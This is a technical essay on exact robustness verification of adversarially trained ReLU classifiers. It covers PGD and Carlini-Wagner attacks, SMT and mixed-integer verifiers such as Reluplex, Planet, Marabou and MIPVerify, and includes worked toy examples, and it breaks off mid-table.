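# Exact verification of adversarially trained networks with mixed-integer and SMT solvers

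## What an attack measures and what a proof measures

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers can test how exposed a network is by attacking it, searching for adversarial examples around each test image. They can also verify it by treating the network as a mathematical function and proving that no permitted alteration changes the label. A successful attack shows that the network can be fooled on that image, but an attack can fail either because the image is safe or because the search was poor. Past results give reason to suspect the search. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven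 relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Adversarial examples still existed for these defences, and modified attacks found them.

The version of adversarial training that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) emerged from that round as one of the strongest defences. It was still unbroken, but nobody had proved that it worked.

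### Networks, perturbation sets and PGD

The networks are ReLU classifiers. Each node in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A positive z passes through unchanged (the ReLU is active), and a negative z becomes 0 (the ReLU is inactive). The last layer gives one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. The scores are a linear function of the input as long as no ReLU switches between active and inactive, and the exact methods all use this property.

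The margin at an input is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so a negative margin means the network misclassifies the input. The perturbation set contains every input that the adversary may substitute for the original. Here it is usually the l∞ ball of radius ε, which contains all images that differ from the original by at most ε in every pixel. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, ε = 0.1 lets the adversary shift all 784 grey pixels of an image at once, each by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. A network is robust at an input if the margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set.

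Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual attack. It starts from a random point of the perturbation set and repeats the update

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

L is the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to shift each pixel to raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel by the step size α in that direction, and the projection Π brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

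Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. The ideal is a min-max problem,

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, S(x) for the perturbation set around x, and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the worst loss the adversary can cause. Nobody can compute it cheaply, so the training procedure runs PGD on each training image and updates the weights on whatever image PGD returns. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, would justify this if the loss were smooth and PGD found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ReLU networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, though in their experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily all the same. The loss at a PGD point can only be equal to the worst-case loss or below it, a point that De Palma (2026) sets out in *Learning Better Certified Models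 from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the quantity it is meant to minimise.

Mądry and colleagues tested how loose that bound is by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

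### A network with two ReLUs

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how PGD can miss. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its margin is

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The nominal input is (0, 0), where m = 2.5 and the classification is correct. The adversary may move each coordinate by up to ε, so the perturbation set is a square. Its two diagonals cut it into four triangles, and within each triangle neither ReLU changes phase.

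| Triangle | Active ReLUs | m(x) | Direction of a PGD step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both | 2.5 − 2x₁ | right |
| Top | only ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | right and up |
| Bottom | only ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | right and down |
| Left | none | 2.5 | no movement |

The two ReLUs add up to at most 2ε in every triangle, and they reach 2ε everywhere on the right-hand edge. The smallest margin in the square is therefore 2.5 − 2ε, which is positive when ε is below 1.25. Adversarial examples appear just beyond that radius. At ε = 1.3, for example, the point (1.3, 0) has a margin of −0.1.

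Suppose PGD runs at ε = 1.3 with any loss that rises as m falls. If it starts in the right triangle, it moves to the right-hand edge and succeeds. If it starts in the top or bottom triangle, it ends in a right-hand corner, where the margin is also −0.1. But in the left triangle, where x₁ < −|x₂|, the gradient is exactly zero, so a run that starts there never moves. That triangle is a quarter of the square, so one run in four fails even though an adversarial example exists.

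The same arithmetic shows why people trust PGD. Adversarial points fill only about 2% of the square at this radius, so a random guess would nearly always fail, whereas PGD succeeds three times in four. The chance that twenty independent runs would all fail is less than one in a trillion. This failure is also easy to notice because the input gradient is zero, which *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), a guide to debugging attacks, lists as a warning sign.

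None of this necessarily carries over to 784 dimensions. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) write in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that PGD succeeds exactly when its starting point lies in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example. In the toy network, that basin covers three quarters of the set. If it covered one millionth, 100,000 restarts would all miss it about nine times in ten, and the attacker would then see only a cluster of similar losses.

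### Bounds from above and from below

The quantity of interest is exact robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point of their perturbation sets. PGD accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack, is never lower than exact robust accuracy. A successful attack finds an adversarial example, which proves that the input is not robust. When the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, but PGD accuracy counts the input as robust. If a network behaved on every test input as the toy network does at ε = 1.3, a single PGD run per input would give a PGD accuracy of about 25%, while the exact robust accuracy would be zero.

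The overstatement shrinks as the attack gets stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with increasing effort:

| PGD steps | Restarts | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

All four rows test the same network, so all four numbers are upper bounds on its true robust accuracy. Extra computation lowered the bound by almost four percentage points, or about 390 of the 10,000 test digits. The table does not show where the decline would stop.

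A verifier approaches from the other side. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it proves robust within its time limit, and each proof covers every point of the perturbation set, whatever attack someone may later invent. Inputs on which the verifier gives up may or may not be robust, so verified accuracy can only understate the truth:

verified accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy.

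*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) states the same two-sided bound and describes the aim of verification research as narrowing the interval.

In practice, the verifier often runs out of time before it can close the interval. Tjeng and colleagues gave their solver up to 1,200 seconds per image on an adversarially trained MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. The network's accuracy under PGD attack was 95.90%. The solver found adversarial examples for some images on which PGD had failed, which lowered the upper bound to 95.79%, and it proved 92.79% of the images robust. It timed out on the remaining 3%. The network's exact robust accuracy therefore lies between 92.79% and 95.79%, and narrowing that range would require more computation or a better solver.

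The field's annual competition still scores tools on these outcomes, under rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a timeout. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation bears the burden of proof, because the organisers can run the network on its counterexample and check the output.

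### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier, given enough time, returns either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every input. An incomplete verifier is faster but may fail to decide, because it analyzes an over-approximation, a larger, simpler set that contains every output the network can produce and some it cannot.

The toy network shows how approximation loosens the bound. A crude incomplete verifier bounds each ReLU separately. Since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2ε to 2ε, each ReLU is at most 2ε, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 4ε. This bound is correct and proves robustness for any ε below 0.625, but the true limit is twice as large. The bound is loose because the first ReLU reaches 2ε only at (ε, ε) and the second only at (ε, −ε), so no single input maximizes both. At ε = 1 the crude bound is −1.5, which is inconclusive, although the network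 is robust with a margin of at least 0.5.

A low verified accuracy may reflect a fragile network or a loose verifier. Maleki and colleagues report an MNIST network on which a method that takes little compute certified 14% of inputs, one that takes more compute certified 22%, and the two in sequence certified 36%, against an upper bound of 48%. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), Chiu, Zhang and colleagues tightened the approximation for perturbations of bounded Euclidean length and raised verified accuracy by between 17% and 57.5% on five networks, without changing the networks. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided, but it can decide more of them if given more time.

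Most of a complete verifier's running time goes to unstable ReLUs. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps one sign over the whole perturbation set, and unstable otherwise. Around (0, 0), both ReLUs of the toy network are unstable at every ε. Around (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, both of their inputs stay between 0.6 and 1.4, so both ReLUs are stably active and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which has a minimum of 0.1. An unstable ReLU may force the solver to treat the active and inactive cases separately. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, do this by case splitting. Mixed-integer solvers, which handle linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers, do it by branch and bound.

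Two unstable ReLUs give four cases, and n of them may give 2ⁿ. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued this in *Reluplex*, and Sälzer and Lange (2021) confirmed it in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repairing flaws in the earlier proof.

### Fixed radius and minimum distortion

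So far, each question has had a yes-or-no answer at one fixed ε. A verifier can also measure the minimum distortion of an input, which is its distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the toy network at (0, 0), this distance is 1.25.

Binary search connects attacks and proofs by locating the minimum distortion, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. A known adversarial example, say (1.6, 0), places that distance between 0 and 1.6, and a complete verifier then checks the midpoint of the remaining interval at each step. It returns proofs at 0.8 and 1.2, then a counterexample at 1.4. After eleven queries the interval is narrower than 0.001, the precision that Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) chose in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. The search takes several verifications per image where a fixed radius needs one, but knowing the minimum distortion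 of every test input gives exact robust accuracy at any ε. It is the fraction of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a minimum distortion larger than ε. An attack alone gives only an upper bound on the minimum distortion, as it does on robust accuracy, because it may miss a nearer adversarial example.

### The open question about adversarial training

The gap between attack and proof matters more for adversarial training than for most defences, because the network is trained against the same attack that is used to evaluate it. The training loss at the points PGD finds can fall because the worst-case loss over the perturbation set has fallen, or because the weights have changed in a way that makes PGD worse at finding high-loss points, as if the flat left triangle of the toy network had grown. The training loss and the later PGD accuracy look the same in both cases.

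In 2017, Carlini and colleagues described it as an open question whether a network trained against PGD resists every perturbation in the allowed set or only those that PGD finds. More attacks could at most reveal perturbations that PGD had missed, and showing that the network resists all of them required a proof. At that time, complete verifiers could handle only networks with a few hundred nodes.

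## The SMT solver Reluplex and the first exact measurement

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could, but these still had only a few hundred ReLUs. Three of its five creators then worked with Nicholas Carlini to measure how far adversarial training moves the nearest adversarial example.

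Reluplex takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition that describes a bad output, and searches for a permitted input that meets the condition, called a counterexample. In SMT terms, the query is satisfiable if a counterexample exists and unsatisfiable if none does. In a robustness query, a counterexample is an adversarial example, so an unsatisfiable result means that the permitted set contains no adversarial examples.

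### Solving the example network by cases

The toy network of the previous section has the margin m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the query asks whether this margin is zero or less anywhere in the square of radius ε. Reluplex gives each ReLU a pair of variables, z for its input and r for its output. With s for the sum of the two outputs, the query consists of

- the equations z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and s = r₁ + r₂;
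- the bounds −ε ≤ x₁ ≤ ε, −ε ≤ x₂ ≤ ε, r₁ ≥ 0, r₂ ≥ 0 and s ≥ 2.5;
- the ReLU constraints r₁ = max(z₁, 0) and r₂ = max(z₂, 0).

Requiring s ≥ 2.5 is the same as requiring m(x) ≤ 0. The equations and bounds alone form a linear program, which standard algorithms solve quickly, but the ReLU constraints make the full problem hard.

A solver can remove them by fixing each ReLU as active or inactive. If ReLU 1 is active, then z₁ ≥ 0 and r₁ = z₁. If it is inactive, then z₁ ≤ 0 and r₁ = 0. Each way of fixing both ReLUs leaves an ordinary linear program:

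| Active ReLUs | s becomes | Largest s at ε = 1 | Largest s at ε = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2x₁ | 2 | 2.6 |
| only ReLU 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2.6 |
| only ReLU 2 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 2.6 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 1 no case reaches 2.5, so all four linear programs are infeasible, which proves that the network is robust at this radius. At ε = 1.3 the case with both ReLUs active is feasible for x₁ between 1.25 and 1.3, so a solver that tries this case first can stop there and return a counterexample such as (1.3, 0).

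General-purpose SMT solvers have no built-in support for ReLUs, so the user must write each one as an either-or statement, which the solver handles by splitting into cases. Katz and colleagues tried four such solvers on eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs, with a limit of four hours per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. The optimisation package Gurobi solved three within about a second each, all without case splitting, and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measures how fast the tools find counterexamples and provides little evidence of how fast they prove that none exists.

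### Repairing before splitting

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and delays the case split as long as possible. Its name is short for "ReLU with simplex".

Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and stores the equations in a table called the tableau. Each row defines one variable, called basic, in terms of variables called non-basic. When the algorithm changes a non-basic variable, it recalculates the basic ones from their rows, so the equations always hold and only the bounds can be violated. If a non-basic variable violates a bound, the algorithm can move it back within the bound directly. If a basic variable does, the algorithm first pivots, rewriting the equations so that the variable swaps roles with a non-basic one that can still move in a direction that reduces the violation. If no such non-basic variable exists, the linear constraints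 contradict each other and the query has no solution.

Reluplex must also repair pairs in which r differs from max(z, 0). It leaves these pairs broken while it repairs bounds. Once all the bounds hold, it picks a broken pair and corrects either z or r, pivoting first if necessary. This may push other variables out of bounds again. The search succeeds when all the bounds hold and r equals max(z, 0) in every pair.

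Here is one possible run on the toy network at ε = 1.3. All variables start at zero.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | r₁ | z₂ | r₂ | s | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s is below 2.5 |
| Raise s, using r₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | pair 1 |
| Raise z₁, using x₁ | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | x₁ is above 1.3; pair 2 |
| Lower x₁, using x₂ | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | pair 2 |
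| Raise r₂ | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | pair 1 |
| Raise r₁, using s | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | nothing |

The run ends at (1.3, 1.2), where the margin is −0.1, without splitting on either ReLU. PGD fails on this network when it starts in the flat left triangle. Reluplex does not follow the gradient of the loss, so a flat region does not cause the same failure. It starts from the failure condition and works back towards an input that could cause it.

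Before the last step, z₁ was 2.5 and r₁ was 2.4, and Reluplex might have repaired pair 1 by lowering z₁ instead of raising r₁. Then x₂ would fall to 1.1, z₂ would rise to 0.2, and pair 2 would be off by 0.1 again. Repairing pair 2 would break pair 1 by the same amount, and the two repairs could alternate for about two dozen rounds before x₂ reached its lower bound. Repairs alone are therefore not guaranteed to finish. Katz and colleagues count the repairs to each pair and split on that ReLU when the count reaches five, a threshold they chose by experiment. The search must then end even if every repair fails, because a network has finitely many ReLUs and at worst the search splits on all of them and works through every case.

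### How tighter bounds remove cases

Proving that no counterexample exists depends more on bounds than on repairs. At ε = 1, z₁ and z₂ are each at most 2, so r₁ and r₂ are too. Since r₁ + r₂ must reach 2.5, each output has to be at least 0.5. Both ReLUs must therefore be active in any solution, which leaves only the top row of the case table. In that row s = 2x₁, which is at most 2 and so cannot reach 2.5. This completes the proof without a split. At ε = 1.3 the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only −0.1 on each output, which adds nothing because ReLU outputs are never negative.

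A ReLU may thus be unstable over the whole perturbation set but have only one possible phase among the inputs that could be adversarial. Reluplex applies such rules to the tableau throughout the search, and each split supplies new bounds. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the phases of all the rest. When the bounds of a variable contradict each other, Reluplex checks which split caused the contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex undoes the last three at once instead of exploring their alternatives.

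Reluplex greatly reduces the search, but it can still take hours. One property requires the aircraft networks to keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on four more. The splits were nested to an average maximum depth of 47, in networks with 300 ReLUs each.

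Robustness queries on these networks, which have only five input variables, became harder as the radius grew. For one input point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and just over four hours at 0.1. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks (2018)* cites such running times, a few hours for a single input point, as the reason exact methods were confined to very small networks.

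Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower, so rounding errors could invalidate what it has "proved". The implementation measures the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilds the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say that these measures increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee them.

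### Planet, Marabou and convolutional networks

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, another solver, which gives the logical search a larger role. Planet uses a satisfiability solver to choose the phases of the ReLUs one after another. Before each new choice, a linear program checks whether the phases chosen so far are compatible with an approximation of the whole network. If they are not, Planet looks for a small subset of them that causes the contradiction and records a clause that forbids this combination for the rest of the search.

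Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound. They split on ReLUs in the same way but approximate the unsplit ones differently. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Reluplex requires only that its output r is at least 0, at least z and at most u. Planet replaces the flat upper limit with a sloping one, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), whose boundary runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the toy network, the true maximum of s is 2ε. Before either solver uses the condition s ≥ 2.5, the flat limits allow s to reach 4ε and the sloping ones only 3ε.

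Ehlers tried Planet on a small convolutional MNIST network with 95% accuracy. For one image of a 3, Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing each pixel outside a fixed border by up to 8% could not make the network classify the image as a 4. At 12%, it had no answer after four hours. The test covered only one image and one wrong label, far too little to estimate robust accuracy.

Reluplex survives mainly through its successor, Marabou, which started as a complete rewrite of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has since replaced the Reluplex repairs as the default. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLU constraints into a single cost and searches for a point where the cost is zero, which avoids the trading of errors between pairs described above. When it has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the largest estimated effect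 on that cost. When Marabou reports that no counterexample exists, it can also write out a proof for a separate program to check, though not yet in combination with all its other features. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition and first among the tools that run on ordinary processors.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* and similar studies, the solver answers many nearly identical queries about one image, and until recently it started each one from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, changed Marabou to keep the combinations of phases that earlier queries ruled out. If a combination is impossible everywhere in a large ball, it is also impossible in any smaller ball inside it, so a query can safely reuse combinations ruled out at larger radii, but not those ruled out only at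 smaller ones. Across three tasks, including the search for the largest safe radius, this made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster.

Reluplex can in principle handle convolutional layers, because they too are weighted sums followed by ReLUs, but they add a great many ReLUs. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues avoid most of these by running Reluplex only on the fully connected layers at the end of an MNIST network. The perturbation set then consists of small changes to the features that the convolutional layers compute. When Reluplex finds misclassified features, the tool tries to reconstruct an image that would produce them, and it discards the example if no such image exists.

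This method generates adversarial images, but it does not give exact robustness in the sense used here. A box around the features can contain combinations that no image produces, and a small change to the pixels can push the features outside the box. Xu and colleagues report that no feature change of up to 0.2 altered the classification of a digit 6, while a change of 0.3 could turn it into a 5, but neither figure can be converted to a pixel radius. After they retrained the network on images from the tool, its accuracy on a separate batch rose from zero to 99.65%. Both batches came from the same tool, so this is little evidence of robustness to other attacks.

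### Binary search for the nearest adversarial example

*Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), later retitled *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, avoided that problem by measuring distances that do not depend on any attack. A "ground-truth" adversarial example is the nearest one to a given input, and its distance from that input is the minimum distortion. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this the first work to seriously calculate the exact robustness of classifiers. Katz and colleagues had already pointed out that repeated queries could do this, and had placed the safe radius of one aircraft input between 0.025 and 0.05.

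The network had to be tiny, with three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs each (72 in all) and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues trained one version normally and another with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They picked ten test images arbitrarily and treated each of the nine wrong labels as a separate target, which gave 90 image-target pairs per network. For each pair, they looked for the smallest change to the image that would make the network choose the target label.

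Every search began with an adversarial example from the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack. PGD looks for a high loss within a fixed radius, whereas CW tries to make the distance itself small. It uses gradient descent to minimise

d(x, x′) + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 ).

Here d is the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, Zᵢ is the network's score for label i, t is the target label, and the constant c sets how much weight the target gets relative to the distance. The second term drops to zero once the target has the highest score.

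Reluplex then ran the binary search from the previous section between zero and the CW distance, to a precision of 10⁻³. A smaller initial upper bound reduces the number of slow queries. With a CW distance of 0.063, the average for the ordinary network, six halvings are enough.

Carlini and colleagues measured two kinds of distance. The l∞ distance, the largest change to any pixel, needs only an upper and a lower bound on each pixel. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels, and Reluplex had no way to express a size, or absolute value. It does support ReLUs, and

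|v| = ReLU(2v) − v.

If v is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.4 − 0.2. If v is −0.2, it is 0 + 0.2. Writing each pixel's change this way turns a limit on the L1 distance into a linear constraint on the outputs of extra ReLUs, without changing the solver's code. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the encoding adds 784 ReLUs to a network that had 72. L1 distances are also larger, so at the same precision the search takes around 13 halvings instead of six. These searches timed out much more often, and on the ordinary network too few finished to support any conclusion.

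### How far adversarial training moved the nearest example

For l∞, 35 of the 90 pairs have an exact answer on both networks. All figures below are means.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distortion, 35 solved pairs | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| CW distance, same 35 pairs | 0.042 | 0.180 |
| Best distance found, all 90 pairs | 0.061 | 0.203 |
| CW distance, all 90 pairs | 0.063 | 0.219 |

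On the solved pairs, adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, or to about 4.2 times the original distance. Carlini and colleagues report this as an average increase of 423%, but 423% is the ratio of the two distances, and the increase is 323%. They describe the result as the first proof, to their knowledge, that a defence had made a network more robust.

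Despite the average gain, the nearest adversarial example was closer on the adversarially trained network in 7 of the 35 pairs, by 12.8% on average. At typical distances, that difference is several times the precision of the search, so the search's stopping point is unlikely to explain it. Carlini and colleagues conclude that judging a defence requires many test points, but they leave open how to choose them.

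The 35 pairs are not a random sample of the 90 either, because they are the ones the solver finished on both networks. It finished 38 pairs on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one, so the selection depended mostly on the ordinary network. CW distances are available for every pair, and on the ordinary network they average 0.042 for the finished pairs and, by subtraction, about 0.078 for the unfinished ones. The solved pairs are therefore mostly those where the ordinary network was especially fragile, which makes the improvement look bigger. Over all 90 pairs, the best distances found differ by a factor of 3.3 instead of 4.2.

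That lower factor is inexact because the best distance found for a pair that timed out is only an upper limit. The published averages still give a lower limit on the improvement. The true mean for the ordinary network is at most 0.061. For the adversarially trained network, the 81 finished pairs average 0.193. Even if the remaining nine had adversarial examples at distance zero, the mean over all 90 would be about 0.174. Although the selection inflates the headline figure, adversarial training still increased the mean distance at least 2.8 times on these 90 pairs, allowing for rounding and the precision of the search.

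### What this says about attacks unseen in training

Carlini and colleagues saw no sign that the network had adapted only to the attack used in training. On both networks, the exact search found distances about 12% smaller than CW's on average, so CW came about as close to the true minimum after adversarial training as before it.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the network was trained with PGD but attacked with CW. If training had made the network resistant to PGD specifically, the direct sign would be a wider gap between the adversarial examples PGD finds and the closest ones that exist, and nobody measured that gap here. CW could have come close to the optimum even if PGD did badly. The gaps are also equal only as percentages. On the 35 solved pairs, the mean gap between CW's result and the true minimum was 0.003 for the ordinary network and 0.015 for the adversarially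 trained one. The larger gap means a wider range of ε at which CW finds nothing although an adversarial example exists.

On individual images the gap could be much larger than 12%, and in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one CW had found. If CW reports a distance of 0.20 and the true distance is 40% lower, an attack-based test will wrongly count the image as safe at every ε between 0.12 and 0.20. The errors also came in clusters. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact search improved on CW by 21% to 47%, depending on the target. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at the original image led away from the nearest example and towards a more distant one. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly in the right direction, gradient descent reached the nearest example much more often. This failure is harder to notice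 than the one in the toy network, where the flat triangle stops the attack altogether, because here the attack still returns an adversarial example.

The exact distances are better evidence on the open question. Within the largest l∞ radius that Reluplex proved safe, no image receives the target label, so no attack can find one. Adversarial training increased these radii severalfold on average. For this network, training against PGD therefore also improved robustness to attacks that were not used in training.

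However, it holds only for changes measured in the same way. A network trained against l∞ perturbations might still be fragile when an adversary makes large changes to a few pixels, which count as small in L1 distance. The L1 searches could have tested this, but so many timed out that either network could have the larger true average. The best L1 distances found over all 90 pairs averaged 7.5 for the ordinary network and 8.1 for the adversarially trained one.

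The distances also do not give an exact robust accuracy. Each is for a single target label, but an ordinary adversary can use whichever of the nine wrong labels is closest, so the average over targets overstates an image's robustness. The paper does not state the ε used in training either. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST, and if Carlini and colleagues did the same, a typical pair had an adversarial example well inside the perturbation set used in training. That would be unsurprising for a network with only 72 ReLUs, since adversarial training is known to need larger networks.

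Measuring the share of test images that are robust at a given ε requires checking thousands of images on networks of a more realistic size. Reluplex was too slow for that, but the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues finds minimum distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster.

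## How a mixed-integer program decides robustness

MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built, translates the network, the perturbation set and the condition for a misclassification into one mixed-integer program, which is a linear program with some whole-number variables. It then passes the program to a general-purpose solver, usually Gurobi, and so benefits from decades of solver development, whereas Reluplex uses its own search procedure. Gurobi had timed out on most of the queries that Katz and colleagues gave it, but Tjeng and colleagues got much further with it, largely because they encoded each ReLU with tighter constraints.

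### One binary variable for each unstable ReLU

As in the previous section, z is the input of a ReLU and r is its output. Suppose that z lies between l and u over the whole perturbation set, with l negative and u positive, so that the ReLU is unstable. The encoding gives it a binary variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, and imposes

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

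Substituting the two values of a shows what the constraints do:

| Constraint | With a = 0 | With a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0 | r ≥ 0 | r ≥ 0 |
| r ≥ z | r ≥ z | r ≥ z |
| r ≤ u·a | r ≤ 0 | r ≤ u |
| r ≤ z − l(1 − a) | r ≤ z − l | r ≤ z |
| All together | r = 0 and z ≤ 0 | r = z and z ≥ 0 |

If a = 0, r must equal 0, so r ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The last constraint has no effect because z − l is never negative. If a = 1, r must equal z, so r ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. The constraint r ≤ u only repeats the known upper bound. When z is exactly 0, either value of a gives r = 0.

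*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves the equivalence in both directions. Applying it to every ReLU describes the whole network exactly, as long as l and u are valid. If they are not, the solver can "prove" something false. In the toy network at ε = 1.3, z₁ and z₂ can each reach 2.6. If someone entered u = 1 for both ReLUs by mistake, the constraints would exclude every input with z₁ or z₂ above 1. The two ReLU outputs could then sum to at most 2, and the solver would report a margin of at least 0.5, although the point (1.3, 0) has a margin of −0.1.

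A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, because r = z whenever l is at least 0 and r = 0 whenever u is at most 0.

The requirement that a be 0 or 1 is what makes the program hard. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, an ordinary linear program remains, the LP relaxation. In it, r ≤ u·a means that a is at least r/u, and r ≤ z − l(1 − a) means that a is at most 1 − (r − z)/(−l). Some value of a satisfies both exactly when

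r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the sloped upper bound that Ehlers used in Planet. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) derives Planet's approximation in the same way, by relaxing the binary variables and then eliminating them.

For the toy network at ε = 1, l is −2 and u is 2, so the relaxation requires r₁ ≤ 1 + z₁/2. At the input (1, 0), z₁ and the true ReLU output are both 1, but the relaxation allows r₁ to be as high as 1.5, with a₁ = 0.75.

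### Finding the bounds

The encoding requires bounds l and u for every ReLU before the search can start. Interval arithmetic computes them with the least computation, by passing ranges through the network one layer at a time. To find the smallest value of a weighted sum, it combines each positive weight with the lower bound of its input and each negative weight with the upper bound. The largest value comes from the opposite choices. In the first hidden layer this gives the exact range, because the adversary can set every pixel independently. In later layers the inputs depend on one another, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so it gives only m ≥ −1.5 for the toy network at ε = 1.

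A slower method finds each bound with a linear program. It takes the part of the network that leads to a given ReLU, relaxes the binary variables, and minimises and then maximises z. Linear programs capture, at least approximately, how the inputs of a layer depend on one another. A third method keeps the binary variables and solves a small mixed-integer program for each bound. It gives the tightest bounds but can take exponential time in the deeper layers.

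Tjeng and colleagues combine the first two methods in what they call progressive tightening. They run interval arithmetic first and use linear programs only for the ReLUs that it has not shown to be stable. A stable ReLU is encoded as r = z or r = 0, so a tighter bound would not change its encoding.

Suppose the toy network's margin m were the input of one more ReLU in a deeper layer. The largest value of m is 2.5 at every radius, so the ReLU is stable if its smallest value is not negative.

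| ε | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from the LP | True minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | not needed | 1.5 | stable after interval arithmetic |
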